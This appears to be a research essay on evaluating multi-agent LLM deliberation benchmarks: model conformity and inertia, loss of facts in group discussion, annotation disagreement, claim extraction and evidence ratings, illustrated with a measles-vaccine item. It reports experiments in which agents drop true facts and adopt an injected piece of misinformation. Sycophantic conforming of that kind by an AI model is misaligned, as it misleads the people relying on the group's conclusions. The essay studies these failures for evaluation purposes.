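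In one format, two models answered at the same time and then read each other's verdict and explanation. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28–41% of their debates. In the other format, the models took turns, so the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, but about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 went first.

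Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that separates inertia, a model's tendency to repeat its own last verdict, from conformity, its tendency to choose verdicts that others have already given. For model $m$ judging dilemma $d$ in round $r$, each possible verdict $v$ gets the score

$$\theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m\,\mathbf{1}[v = v_{m,r-1}] + \gamma^{\text{prev}}_m\, n^{\text{prev}}_v + \gamma^{\text{within}}_m\, n^{\text{within}}_v,$$

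and a higher score means a higher probability that the model chooses that verdict. The first two terms capture how much the model and the dilemma favor the verdict in general. The third adds the inertia $\alpha_m$ if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round. The last two count how often the verdict has appeared in earlier rounds and earlier in the current round, each multiplied by a conformity coefficient. Converted to odds ratios, the main estimates are:

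| Model | Inertia | Conformity within a round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 |

GPT-4.1's odds of giving a verdict were 8.31 times as high if it had just given that verdict, and 9.20 times as high if it had seen a peer give it earlier in the same round. GPT-4.1 therefore had both the strongest inertia and the strongest conformity within a round, and the format determined which of them appeared. Its dissent nearly always survived when it answered at the same time as its peer, but when it answered second, it often never expressed the dissent that a survival score is meant to count.

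Some of the changes may have had little to do with peers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also asked each model to judge the posts alone. Gemini's solo verdict matched its first verdict in the simultaneous debates only about 54% of the time, compared with about 86% for GPT-4.1. The solo prompt was different, which accounts for part of the mismatch, but a model this changeable would probably revise many verdicts even without peers.

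Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The overlap between the two models' values rose by 30–60% in debates that began with disagreement and ended in agreement, but by only 6–17% in debates that never reached agreement. One model may have persuaded the other to weigh different values, or a model that switched for some other reason may have repeated its partner's justification. The labels don't show which happened.

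Instructions also affected how often debates ended without agreement. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to prioritize convincing their opponent, the share for debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 rose from 9.4% to 18.4%. They caution that newer models, which reason before answering, may behave differently.

### Tracking facts and stances separately

DelibTrace, the framework that Wan and colleagues built, follows the facts in a discussion as well as the agents' stances. This brings it closer to what a mixed item requires. It contains 710 ethics items, drawn from the same Reddit forum, and 1,044 news items. GPT-5 prepares each item in three steps:

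1. It breaks the background text into atomic facts, short statements that each express one piece of information and make sense on their own. It leaves out opinions unless the text attributes them to someone.
2. It merges facts that overlap and deletes those unrelated to the main idea. This reduces the average from 31.6 facts to 11.8 for ethics items, and from 47.0 to 15.8 for news items.
3. It marks a fact as critical if the fact could influence the answer to the item's yes-or-no question. On average, 7.6 facts per ethics item and 8.2 per news item are critical.

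GPT-5 then sorts the facts into four overlapping sets, each meant to resemble what a person with partial knowledge might know. Each agent starts with one of these sets.

Wan and colleagues measure fact retention with the Jaccard index, which is the number of facts two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For the whole group, they compare the facts the agents started with to those in any agent's latest message. For a single agent, they compare its starting facts to those in its own message. The single-agent score can mislead, because an agent that keeps its four facts and learns four more scores 0.5, the same as an agent that forgets two of its four and learns none. The group score avoids this problem because the group starts with all the facts.

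GPT-4.1 groups lost the most facts. On news items, they retained 32% of the critical facts, while Gemini 3 groups retained 65% and Qwen 3.5 groups 72% under the same conditions. Most of GPT-4.1's loss came from the discussion. Its groups lost 67.8 percentage points of critical facts on news items when the agents talked, compared with 19.2 points when they revised their messages without input from peers. Wan and colleagues report this control for facts but not for stances.

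A group mixing GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 retained 59.8% of the critical facts on news items, while a group mixing three GPT versions retained 35.7%. Wan and colleagues conclude that diverse models slow the loss of facts. But groups that used only one of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 averaged close to 59.8%, so the gain may come from including models that drop fewer facts.

The surviving facts can also give a false picture even though each is true. GPT-5 judged that, for 64.5% of ethics items and 58.4% of news items, the facts remaining anywhere in the group after three rounds would seriously mislead a reader.

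Stance entropy fell steadily as the agents talked. The final majority stance usually matched the answer that the underlying model gave when Wan and colleagues asked it directly. The match rate was between 59% and 76%, depending on the model, the type of item and who could read whose messages. A minority view on a question of values may therefore be more likely to survive if the underlying model already tends toward it.

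Three human annotators checked how the items were prepared. To test GPT-5's labels for critical facts, they picked the critical fact from pairs. Their choices matched the labels at a rate of 0.767, where guessing would give about 0.5, and agreement among the annotators was 0.541. They agreed much more on which stance a message took, at 0.947. Stevenson's account would predict this difference, since he held that people's attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant to a dispute. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* also describes value conflict as partly a conflict over which facts matter. Someone who puts parental choice first may consider the rate of vaccine side effects critical and the rate of infection in schools secondary, while someone who puts public health first may do the reverse.

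DelibTrace also has no comparable record of values. The first step removes most opinions, so an evaluative claim such as "parents should decide" seldom becomes a unit that a scorer can track. The agents' starting stances are also assigned, and don't have to follow from the facts they receive.

### A stubborn prompt and a misinformed agent

Wan and colleagues tested whether a different prompt would prevent these losses. The default prompt tells agents to consider other views carefully and to change their own only if sufficiently persuaded. A "stubborn" version adds one sentence telling them to prioritize their original view and keep it unless the evidence against it is overwhelming. The stubborn agents maintained much more diverse stances than agents given the default prompt or an "open-minded" one, but fact retention barely changed. A benchmark that rewarded this gain in diversity would favor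 agents that resist changing their minds, regardless of the basis for their stance.

In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote a plausible piece of misinformation based on each news article. One GPT-4.1 agent received it as evidence, along with a stance opposite to everyone else's, while the other agents received true facts. Wan and colleagues call this agent malicious, but as they describe the setup, it has false evidence and no instructions to deceive. It is in much the same position as an agent that sincerely believes a false claim, so the experiment is a good test of what happens to a mistaken minority.

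The misinformation appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, and 37.4% of the other agents included it in their own conclusions. GPT-5 scored both measures, counting paraphrases and partial statements, so the figures may include some weak restatements of the false claim. Only 12.6% of the groups in which the misinformation appeared early had dropped it by the end. Yet GPT-4.1 identified every piece of misinformation when given the whole article, and the truthful agents together had the facts to refute the false claim.

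The misinformed agent also reduced the other agents' retention of critical facts to 19.3%. Wan and colleagues compare this with 46.5% without the misinformed agent, but that number matches their result for ethics items. The corresponding result for news items is 32.2%, so the drop is smaller but still large. In the worst condition, 82.4% of the truthful agents ended up agreeing with the misinformed agent.

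Stance entropy would misrepresent a discussion like this. In a group of nine truthful agents and one misinformed agent, it starts at 0.33. If the misinformed agent wins over four of the others, entropy rises to its maximum of 0.69, and the discussion appears more diverse. If the truthful agents correct the misinformed one, entropy falls to zero, which looks like a complete loss of dissent. The numbers would be the same if the lone agent had accepted all the facts and dissented because it believed parents should decide. A scorer can tell these cases apart only by examining the claims behind each stance.

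## Choosing contested items and splitting them into claims

A scorer needs to know which claims lie behind a stance, and a benchmark designer can work out most of them before any agent sees the item. The designer first has to choose the items. Questions that divide people are the obvious candidates, but people may disagree about a value, a fact, or what the question means.

### What a divided vote shows

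Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) built the No-Consensus Benchmark from questions of this kind in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*. The benchmark draws on ten datasets and tests whether language models stay neutral when they answer questions, judge answers or debate. Each question has two possible answers, and the benchmark treats both as valid. For several of the datasets, Radharapu and colleagues kept only questions on which at most 70% of people had chosen the same answer.

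This filter picks up disagreement of any kind. One dataset it applies to includes a story that begins with a man buying a rooster and ends with the discovery that roosters crow whenever they feel like it. Annotators had to choose whether, in between, the rooster never crowed or the man built it a house in the backyard. Any disagreement probably came from how they read the story, not from their values.

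Other parts of the benchmark have no such filter. One is a random sample of 100 questions on which web pages conflict, including "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" Another consists of unsolved questions, such as whether there are parallel universes. Both questions are factual, so "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct. Neutrality is sensible on parallel universes because nobody knows the answer, but rewarding it on Adam and Eve treats the two answers as equally credible just because people have published both.

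The measles item would pass the 70% filter, since seven of the ten agents are on one side. It would also pass if all three dissenters believed the vaccine causes autism and none cared about parental choice. An item that split people nine to one would fail, although the one in ten may be the kind of value minority the benchmark is supposed to track. A designer can use divided votes to find candidate items, but has to look at people's reasons to learn what divides them.

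### Separating mistakes from differences in judgment

Researchers who collect labels for machine learning have a similar problem. When annotators label the same text differently, some may have made mistakes, while others may have a defensible reading. Most work treats this variation as either all noise or all genuine, according to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025).

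Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate the two. They used natural language inference, a task in which annotators assume that one sentence is true and decide whether a second sentence is then true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Four annotators worked through 500 sentence pairs from a collection known for low agreement, in two rounds:

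1. Each annotator chose one or more labels for each pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 explanations.
2. At least a month later, each annotator read all the explanations for each pair, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The annotator's own explanations were among them.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if the annotators who chose it later reject every explanation they gave for it. In one item, the first sentence gives 5 or 6 cents as a possible low price for newspaper preprints, and the second is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." Two annotators chose neutral because the first sentence sets no upper limit. A third chose contradiction because the price was in cents, not dollars, but later rejected this explanation. The contradiction label therefore counts as an error, even though two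 other annotators had accepted the explanation.

The annotators rejected 221 of their own explanations, which left 129 of the 878 distinct labels with no remaining explanation. (Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 items. Since this is more than 129, it presumably includes items in which an annotator rejected one explanation but another still supported the label.) Without the rejected explanations, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. Mistakes therefore accounted for part of the disagreement, but much of it remained.

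Agreement rose further, to 0.69, when the researchers kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. But this second standard lets a majority reject an unusual reading that its author still defends. A designer who wants to protect minority views has good reason to prefer the author's own judgment.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, show how much the choice of standard matters. They describe the answer that annotator $i$ considers true for item $j$ as

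$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the shared interpretation of the item and $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's stable departure from it. If there is only one truth, $\delta_{ij}$ is part of the error. If annotators can each have a defensible truth of their own, it isn't, and an annotator errs only by failing to express their own view.

Chew and colleagues applied both definitions of error to the VariErr data. The odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others when judged against the consensus, but about a third lower when judged against the annotators' own later judgments. A label that counts as an error against the consensus may therefore be a reading that the annotator still endorses. The first result is partly circular, however, because the researchers inferred ambiguity from the annotations themselves.

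They also propose a test of which definition suits a task. It measures whether certain pairs of annotators consistently accept each other's reasoning, after adjusting for item difficulty and each annotator's leniency. Strong patterns suggest that the annotators have different but coherent perspectives. But people who believe that vaccines cause autism would also consistently accept one another's reasoning, so coherence isn't evidence that a perspective is free of factual error.

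The two-round method also misses sincere false beliefs. The VariErr annotators could find their mistakes by rereading two sentences, because those sentences contained everything relevant. But the dissenter who believes that the vaccine causes autism could reread its explanation a month later and still find that it makes sense, because the explanation does support the verdict, even though it is false. A scorer needs outside evidence to catch such an error.

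Language models can also be inconsistent when they review their own reasoning. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had four models write explanations for the possible labels on the VariErr items and then rate those explanations from 0 to 1. Llama-3.3-70B gave its explanations an average of 0.85 when it saw them one at a time, but 0.65 when it saw all its explanations for an item together. The best setup was only moderately good at finding labels that human annotators had rejected. Annotators had rejected 31 of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspect, compared with about 15 for random guessing. When a model mislabels an item, a designer should also check whether the item itself is ambiguous. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) estimates this ambiguity with a small test on human annotators.

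Zuo and colleagues also trained small models to predict how 100 crowdworkers would divide on other items. Removing the errors that human annotators had found in their own labels made the predictions worse, possibly because crowdworkers make mistakes too and a model has to predict some of those mistakes to predict their answers well. If so, a model can accurately predict how people divide without distinguishing their reasonable disagreements from their mistakes. Zuo and colleagues warn that if language models do the filtering, their biases could push out minority perspectives. They suggest keeping low-scoring labels as ambiguous cases for further review.

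### A procedure for splitting an item

There is no accepted standard for splitting a contested item into claims. The procedure below combines methods from research on annotation, fact-checking and argument:

1. Write out the arguments for each verdict.
2. Break each argument into claims that make sense on their own.
3. Label each claim as factual, evaluative or a recommendation, which is a proposal for a specific action.
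4. Add any premises that the argument needs but leaves unstated.
5. Mark the claims on which each verdict depends.

The arguments should come from people or agents who hold the view. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked annotators for explanations at the time of labeling because reasons supplied later by someone else may not be the annotator's own. A deliberation benchmark can use the rationales that agents write before the discussion. One verdict may need several arguments, as the measles dissenters illustrate.

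For the second step, a designer could use fact-checking tools, which already use language models to split text into claims. Early versions treated almost everything as a fact to check. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that one such tool had extracted "3.2 is a number" and had split a description of a museum into four overlapping claims. Their own tool extracts only claims that evidence could verify, and skips advice and subjective opinions. Human raters preferred its output to the earlier tool's in 93% of comparisons. But on the measles item it would probably skip "parents should decide", as DelibTrace's fact extraction would.

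A tool that keeps subjective claims is more useful here. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) checks each turn of a conversation against a reference text and the claims made so far. It labels each claim it can't verify as subjective, contradicted, lacking in evidence or an admission of uncertainty. Subjective claims stay in the record, so the system can detect if a speaker later contradicts them.

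VISTA also extracts claims that a speaker takes for granted. From "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique", it extracts the claim that embroidery is a needlework technique. This matters in arguments because a dissenter who refers to "all the children this vaccine has made autistic" relies on the claim that the vaccine causes autism without stating it.

Splitting a sentence too finely can remove the claim that people dispute. Song and colleagues give the example of the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Separating the impeachment from the precedent loses the connection between them, which is what a historian would dispute. "Infections fell because schools required the vaccine" should also stay whole, since someone could accept that infections fell and that schools required the vaccine, but deny that the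 requirement caused the fall.

The unstated premises are harder to supply. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had annotators do this for enthymemes (arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion) in tweets about immigration and COVID-19. The annotators first identified the argument's general pattern, such as a moral condemnation or an accusation of hypocrisy. They wrote the rule behind the pattern as an if-then statement, then added whatever else the conclusion needed to follow logically. In one tweet, the writer accuses someone of mandating a useless vaccine and taking away the writer's rights, and concludes that this person belongs in jail. The missing premise is that doing those things is morally wrong.

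Checking that an argument is logically complete is useful, but any argument becomes valid if an annotator adds "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion", which reveals nothing about the reasoning. Starting from a recognized pattern of argument helps avoid this. An annotator may also create a straw man by adding a premise that the speaker would reject. To guard against this, a designer can ask people or agents on each side whether they accept the premises added on their behalf.

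To mark what a verdict depends on, it helps to treat each argument as a set of claims that together are enough to support the verdict. If an agent has $k$ such arguments, $A_1, \ldots, A_k$, its verdict depends on claim $c$ only if $c$ appears in all of them:

$$c \in A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \cdots \cap A_k.$$

This test works when each argument is sufficient by itself. Often several considerations together support a verdict that none would support alone. The designer should then treat them as one argument and say so.

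### How reliably people apply the labels

The Cornell eRulemaking Corpus, which Park and Cardie, in *A Corpus of eRulemaking User Comments for Measuring Evaluability of Arguments*, describe, is a good starting point for the labels in the third step. It contains 731 public comments on a proposed US rule for debt collectors. Annotators divided them into 4,931 units, each a sentence or clause, and gave each unit one of five labels:

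- Fact: an objective claim that public evidence can verify.
- Testimony: a claim about the commenter's own situation or experience.
- Value: a judgment that doesn't call for a specific action.
- Policy: a proposal for a specific action.
- Reference: a citation or link to a source.

A deliberation benchmark can label fact and testimony as factual, value as evaluative, and policy as a recommendation. References are sources of evidence for claims. Recommendations should have their own label because they are often the conclusions of arguments that mix facts and values. In the corpus, commenters gave support for 51% of policy proposals but only 28% of value judgments.

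Park and Cardie's scheme needs two adjustments for a policy benchmark. It treats predictions as unverifiable because the evidence isn't available when someone makes the claim. The benchmark should count a prediction such as "a school requirement would raise vaccination rates" as factual, because evidence could settle it later. Park and Cardie also note that policy proposals typically contain words such as "should", and an annotator relying on that cue might label "parents should decide on their children's medical treatment" as a recommendation. Evaluative is a better label, because the claim states a principle that applies to many decisions.

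Two recent projects separate facts from interpretation in other ways. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) comes from a company that uses language models to analyze customer calls. Its annotators check claims such as "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage" by separating concrete words, such as "plan", from interpretive ones, such as "chose". *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) splits reviews of scientific papers into claims and uses a language model, o4-mini, to tag each as factual or subjective.

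The table lists the agreement that researchers report for different labeling tasks. Cohen's kappa ($\kappa$) uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha ($\alpha$).

| Source | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Park and Cardie | Type of claim (fact, testimony, value, policy or reference) | α = 0.65 |
| Park and Cardie | Which claims support which | α = 0.44 |
| Lewis and colleagues | Whether a claim is verifiable and, if not, why | α = 0.83 |
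| Shin and colleagues | Whether a claim about a call is accurate | κ = 0.28 without a guideline, 0.58 with one, 0.82 after removing ambiguous items |
| Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues | How far a paper supports a reviewer's claim | κ = 0.96 |
| Pastor and Oostdijk | Whether a tweet leaves part of an argument unstated | α = 0.52 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the schemes, because the texts and tasks differ. Lewis and colleagues' annotators had a reference text, which makes it easier to judge whether a claim has support. Shin and colleagues reached 0.82 only by removing the claims that people could reasonably judge either way. That makes sense when every claim in a benchmark needs a correct answer, but a designer who did the same with contested policy items might remove the disagreements that the benchmark is about.

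The 0.96 measures how well two people agreed about the evidence for 300 claims, so it does not support using a model to tag claims as factual or subjective. Those tags came from o4-mini, which labeled 444 of the 800 claims factual and 356 subjective. Two other language models judged the evidence for each claim, and a person had to break the tie on 41.4% of the factual claims and 38.2% of the subjective ones, so the factual claims were no easier to check. A designer who uses a model to tag claims should have people label a sample independently and report how often their labels match the model's.

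In the Cornell corpus, many of the annotators' disagreements over whether a sentence was fact or value came from sentences that contained both. One commenter called it unfortunate that debt collectors can deny people due process and get away with it. The annotators had to decide whether the main point was the regret or the statement about what collectors can do. Splitting the sentence into two claims means they no longer have to choose, although Park and Cardie point out that smaller units are harder for software to identify. Some claims are still hard to label after splitting, so annotators need an "unclear" option.

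Annotators agreed less about which claims support which than about each claim's type. This is a bigger concern for mixed items, because a scorer needs the support links to know what a verdict depends on. Annotators may agree even less about missing premises. The 0.52 for tweets covers only whether something is missing, and Pastor and Oostdijk cite an earlier project in which annotators wrote the missing premises freely and their wording overlapped by only 32%. Different wordings can express the same premise, but relying on a single annotator for this step would be risky. Designers should report agreement separately for the labels, the added premises and the dependence marks, because high agreement on the labels is weak evidence of agreement on the other two.

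### Facts from experts, weights from the public

In a 1976 article, the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman described how they had used a similar separation earlier in the 1970s to help settle a dispute in Denver. The police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they considered more effective at stopping an attacker. Critics objected that these bullets would cause worse injuries. By arguing about which bullet was better, both sides were mixing questions about ballistics with questions about the value of different outcomes.

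Hammond and Adelman divided the question. Experts in ballistics and medicine rated a range of bullets on their likely effects: how well each would stop a person, how severe an injury it would cause, and how much it would endanger bystanders. Officials and members of the public judged how much each effect should matter. A formula then combined the two sets of judgments. In simplified form, the score of bullet $b$ was

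$$S_b = w_1 x_{b1} + w_2 x_{b2} + w_3 x_{b3},$$

where $x_{b1}$, $x_{b2}$ and $x_{b3}$ are the experts' ratings, with higher numbers for more desirable effects, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the value weights. With equal weights, the formula identified a bullet that the experts rated as better at stopping a person than the existing one and less likely to cause severe injury. The city council accepted it.

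The experts predicted what a bullet would do, and the public judged how much an injury matters. A benchmark designer can divide the work on a mixed item the same way, with specialists checking the factual claims and people with different values judging the evaluative ones. But someone must first choose which effects to rate. That choice is partly evaluative, and any effect left off the list has no influence on the result.

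Experts can also be uncertain or disagree, and a single average rating hides this. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992), in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that policymakers often fail to apply scientific information effectively, and that a major reason is that they overlook methods for handling uncertainty in scientific judgments. A claim table should therefore record how confident the experts are in each factual claim.

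The formula also assumes that people are willing to trade one effect against another. The parental-choice dissenter might do so, giving parental control a large but finite weight. But it might instead hold that parents have a right to decide, however many infections a requirement would prevent. No finite weight can express that view, so the designer has to write it as a claim in words.

### The claims in the measles item

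The claims below result from applying the five steps to "Should measles vaccination be required for school entry?" The stated claims come from the arguments of the seven majority agents and the three dissenters, and the added ones are the unstated premises of those arguments.

| | Claim | Type | Stated or added | Whose verdict depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Measles spreads easily among unvaccinated schoolchildren. | Factual | Stated | Majority |
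| F2 | The vaccine prevents most measles infections in children who receive it. | Factual | Stated | Majority |
| F3 | A school requirement would raise vaccination rates. | Factual | Added | Majority |
| F4 | The measles vaccine causes autism. | Factual | Stated | Autism dissenter; majority, which needs it to be false |
| F5 | A school requirement would take the decision away from parents. | Factual | Added | Parental-choice dissenter |
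| V1 | Preventing measles does not justify causing autism. | Evaluative | Added | Autism dissenter |
| V2 | Parents should decide on their children's medical treatment. | Evaluative | Stated | Parental-choice dissenter |
| V3 | Protecting schoolchildren from measles outweighs parental choice. | Evaluative | Stated | Majority; parental-choice dissenter, which rejects it |
| R1 | Schools should require measles vaccination. | Recommendation | Stated | Majority's verdict |
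| R2 | Schools should not require measles vaccination. | Recommendation | Stated | Dissenters' verdict |

The autism dissenter's argument looks purely factual until the designer adds the premise that preventing measles does not justify causing autism. Most of the majority would probably accept that premise, which helps confirm that this dissenter disagrees with them about the vaccine's effects and not about how much children's health matters.

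The parental-choice dissenter's argument appeals to values, but it also assumes that a school requirement would take the decision away from parents. That factual premise would be false, or at least much weaker, if any parent could get an exemption by signing a form. The item should therefore specify whether exemptions are available. Otherwise two agents with the same values could reach different verdicts because they imagine different laws.

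This dissenter's position also depends on more than the principle that parents should decide. Someone in the majority could accept that principle for most medical treatment but make an exception for contagious diseases. The two sides disagree about whether protecting schoolchildren outweighs parental choice, so a scorer should track that claim as well as the general principle.

The third dissenter, which holds both views, doesn't appear in the last column for any of the claims F1 to V3 because it has two arguments that share no claims, and either is enough to support its verdict. Its verdict therefore doesn't depend on the autism claim, but that claim is still false, and a scorer should count it as an error.

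The last column describes the arguments as written, which may not be what an agent's verdict depends on. If an agent mentions only autism, its verdict may also depend on a preference for parental choice, so correcting the false claim that the vaccine causes autism might not change the verdict.

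## Deciding which factual claims are settled and which resist classification

A scorer can count the autism dissenter as mistaken only if someone has decided that the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism. Every other factual claim in a benchmark's answer key requires the same kind of decision, and many claims in policy disputes are less certain than this one. A designer therefore needs a rule for how much evidence is enough to treat a claim as settled. Deliberation benchmarks have no accepted rule, but fact-checkers and climate scientists have written rules for similar work, and a designer can combine them.

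### Four ratings for factual claims

*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presents a dataset of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had examined. Each claim has one of four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The fourth label covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by omitting important context.

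Several annotators worked on each claim in turn. One rewrote it so that it made sense alone, for example by adding the country and date missing from "unemployment is rising". Another broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answered them from web sources published before the claim, and chose a label. The next annotator saw only the claim, the questions and the answers, and also chose a label. The two labels differed for about a quarter of the claims, and new annotators repeated the last two steps for those. If the labels still differed, the researchers discarded the claim. A benchmark designer could copy this check to test whether the recorded evidence justifies the label to someone who hasn't read the fact-checker's conclusion.

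Schlichtkrull and colleagues also discarded predictions, but policy items depend on them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research, routinely has to rate predictions. In a 2010 guidance note, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues told the panel's authors to judge the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. The authors combine these judgments into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms for it: "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Confidence is different from probability, since a person can have very high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads.

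This scale for a deliberation benchmark draws on both models:

| Rating | What the evidence must look like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Robust evidence from more than one method, and high agreement among independent expert reviews that the claim is true | Measles spreads easily among unvaccinated schoolchildren. |
| Refuted | Evidence of the same standard that the claim is false | The measles vaccine causes autism. |
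| Open | Missing, weak or conflicting evidence on a question that research could settle | A school requirement would make hesitant parents distrust other vaccines more. |
| Not checkable | Evidence that nobody can realistically obtain | Most legislators who voted for the requirement privately doubted that it would work. |

To refute a claim that an effect exists, researchers need studies that found no effect but would probably have detected one large enough to matter to the argument. If nobody has looked for the effect, the claim is still open. Evidence can settle predictions too. The evidence for "A school requirement would raise vaccination rates" comes from places that have introduced or tightened such requirements.

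The AVeriTeC labels "supported" and "refuted" correspond to the first two ratings, although a fact-check that answers two or three questions is a lower standard than agreement among expert reviews. "Not enough evidence" corresponds to the open rating. The fourth label should be split because it covers both conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. A claim on which good sources conflict is open, but a cherry-picked claim is true, so the designer should rate it as established and add the missing context as a separate claim.

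Some claims look uncheckable only because they are incomplete. "A school requirement would take the decision away from parents" looks uncheckable until the designer specifies whether parents can get exemptions. Other claims leave out the speaker's reasoning. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discuss the claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks, which is hard to check without knowing the reasoning behind it, namely that manufacturers need a chemical extracted from sharks. A designer baffled by an agent's claim should look for the reasoning in the agent's rationale before rating the claim.

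### Why an open claim is not an error

In 1979, the Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed curved bacteria in samples of stomach tissue. He and another doctor, Barry Marshall, came to believe that the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, caused stomach inflammation and ulcers. Most specialists blamed stomach acid, often together with stress, and many doubted that bacteria could live in the stomach.

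In 1984, Marshall and Warren reported in *The Lancet* that they had examined 100 people and found the bacteria in almost all of those with ulcers. This suggested that the bacteria caused ulcers, but they might instead have colonized tissue that was already damaged. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria and developed inflammation, though not an ulcer. A trial that he, Warren and their colleagues published in 1988 provided stronger evidence. Ulcers returned within a year in 21% of the patients whose infection had cleared and 84% of those whose infection persisted. In 1994, an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren received a Nobel Prize.

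On the scale above, "bacteria cause most stomach ulcers" was open in 1984 and established by 1994. Suppose a 1984 benchmark had asked whether doctors should treat ulcers with antibiotics, and its answer key had marked as false every claim that experts hadn't accepted. It would have classified Marshall and Warren as a mistaken minority and rewarded a group for talking them out of the right answer. The designer couldn't have fixed this by scoring the majority as wrong, because the evidence to show they were wrong didn't exist yet. While a claim is open, nobody can tell whether the minority is mistaken, so a scorer has no grounds for calling either side's position an error.

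An agent can still make a mistake about an open claim by overstating the evidence for it. "Researchers have proved that bacteria cause ulcers" was false in 1984, even though bacteria do cause ulcers. A scorer can rate a claim of proof as a separate factual claim.

In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no such bacteria in samples from more than 1,000 patients, and a designer could easily have rated their absence as established on that evidence. Palmer used a stain that shows the bacteria poorly, while Warren used a silver stain that makes them visible. The scale therefore requires evidence from more than one method before a claim is rated established. Some ratings will still turn out to be wrong, and a few agents will lose points for claims that are later confirmed.

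### When an official source changes its position

An easy way to fill in an answer key is to defer to an official source. For the autism claim, an obvious choice was the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its *Autism and Vaccines* (2024) reported that researchers had found no link between autism and any vaccine ingredient, and made a similar statement about vaccines themselves.

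On November 19, 2025, the CDC rewrote its page *Autism and Vaccines* at the direction of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, as Koda reported for CNN. The agency stopped supporting the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, calling it "not an evidence-based claim" because research had not "ruled out" a link between autism and infant vaccines. The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" remained, with an asterisk and a footnote explaining that the CDC had kept it because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. Anyone basing an answer key on the page would have had to choose between the heading and the text.

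Scientific and advocacy organizations objected quickly. In AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025), a group of national organizations called the new claim false and cited dozens of high-quality studies covering millions of people. The World Health Organization restated in December that vaccines do not cause autism, according to Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026).

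But an agency can be right when most experts are wrong, so a designer should also look at the CDC's argument. Part of it depends on grouping different vaccines together. The CDC quotes a 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, which found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A federal review in 2021 found no new studies on that question. Voices for Vaccines, an advocacy group, points out that reviewers often use this phrase because a condition is rare or there are too few cases to study, not because they see warning signs. A designer who relied only on these two reviews might rate a claim about that one group of vaccines as open, though this wouldn't make the claim likely.

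The measles item concerns a different vaccine, MMR (measles, mumps and rubella). On MMR, the same Institute of Medicine review concluded that the evidence "favors rejection of a causal relationship". The CDC acknowledges that the reviews found no association with autism, "with a high strength of evidence", but objects that the underlying studies were observational, cannot prove causation, and may have missed vulnerable groups of children.

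The best of the studies answer much of this objection. Hviid and colleagues (2019), in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, followed 657,461 children in Denmark. The rate of autism diagnoses among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. The upper end of this interval corresponds to an increase of only 2%. The researchers also found no increase when they looked separately at children with autistic siblings or other risk factors. Honda, Shimizu and Rutter (2005) found that autism diagnoses in a district of Yokohama, Japan, continued to rise among children born after MMR vaccination there had stopped.

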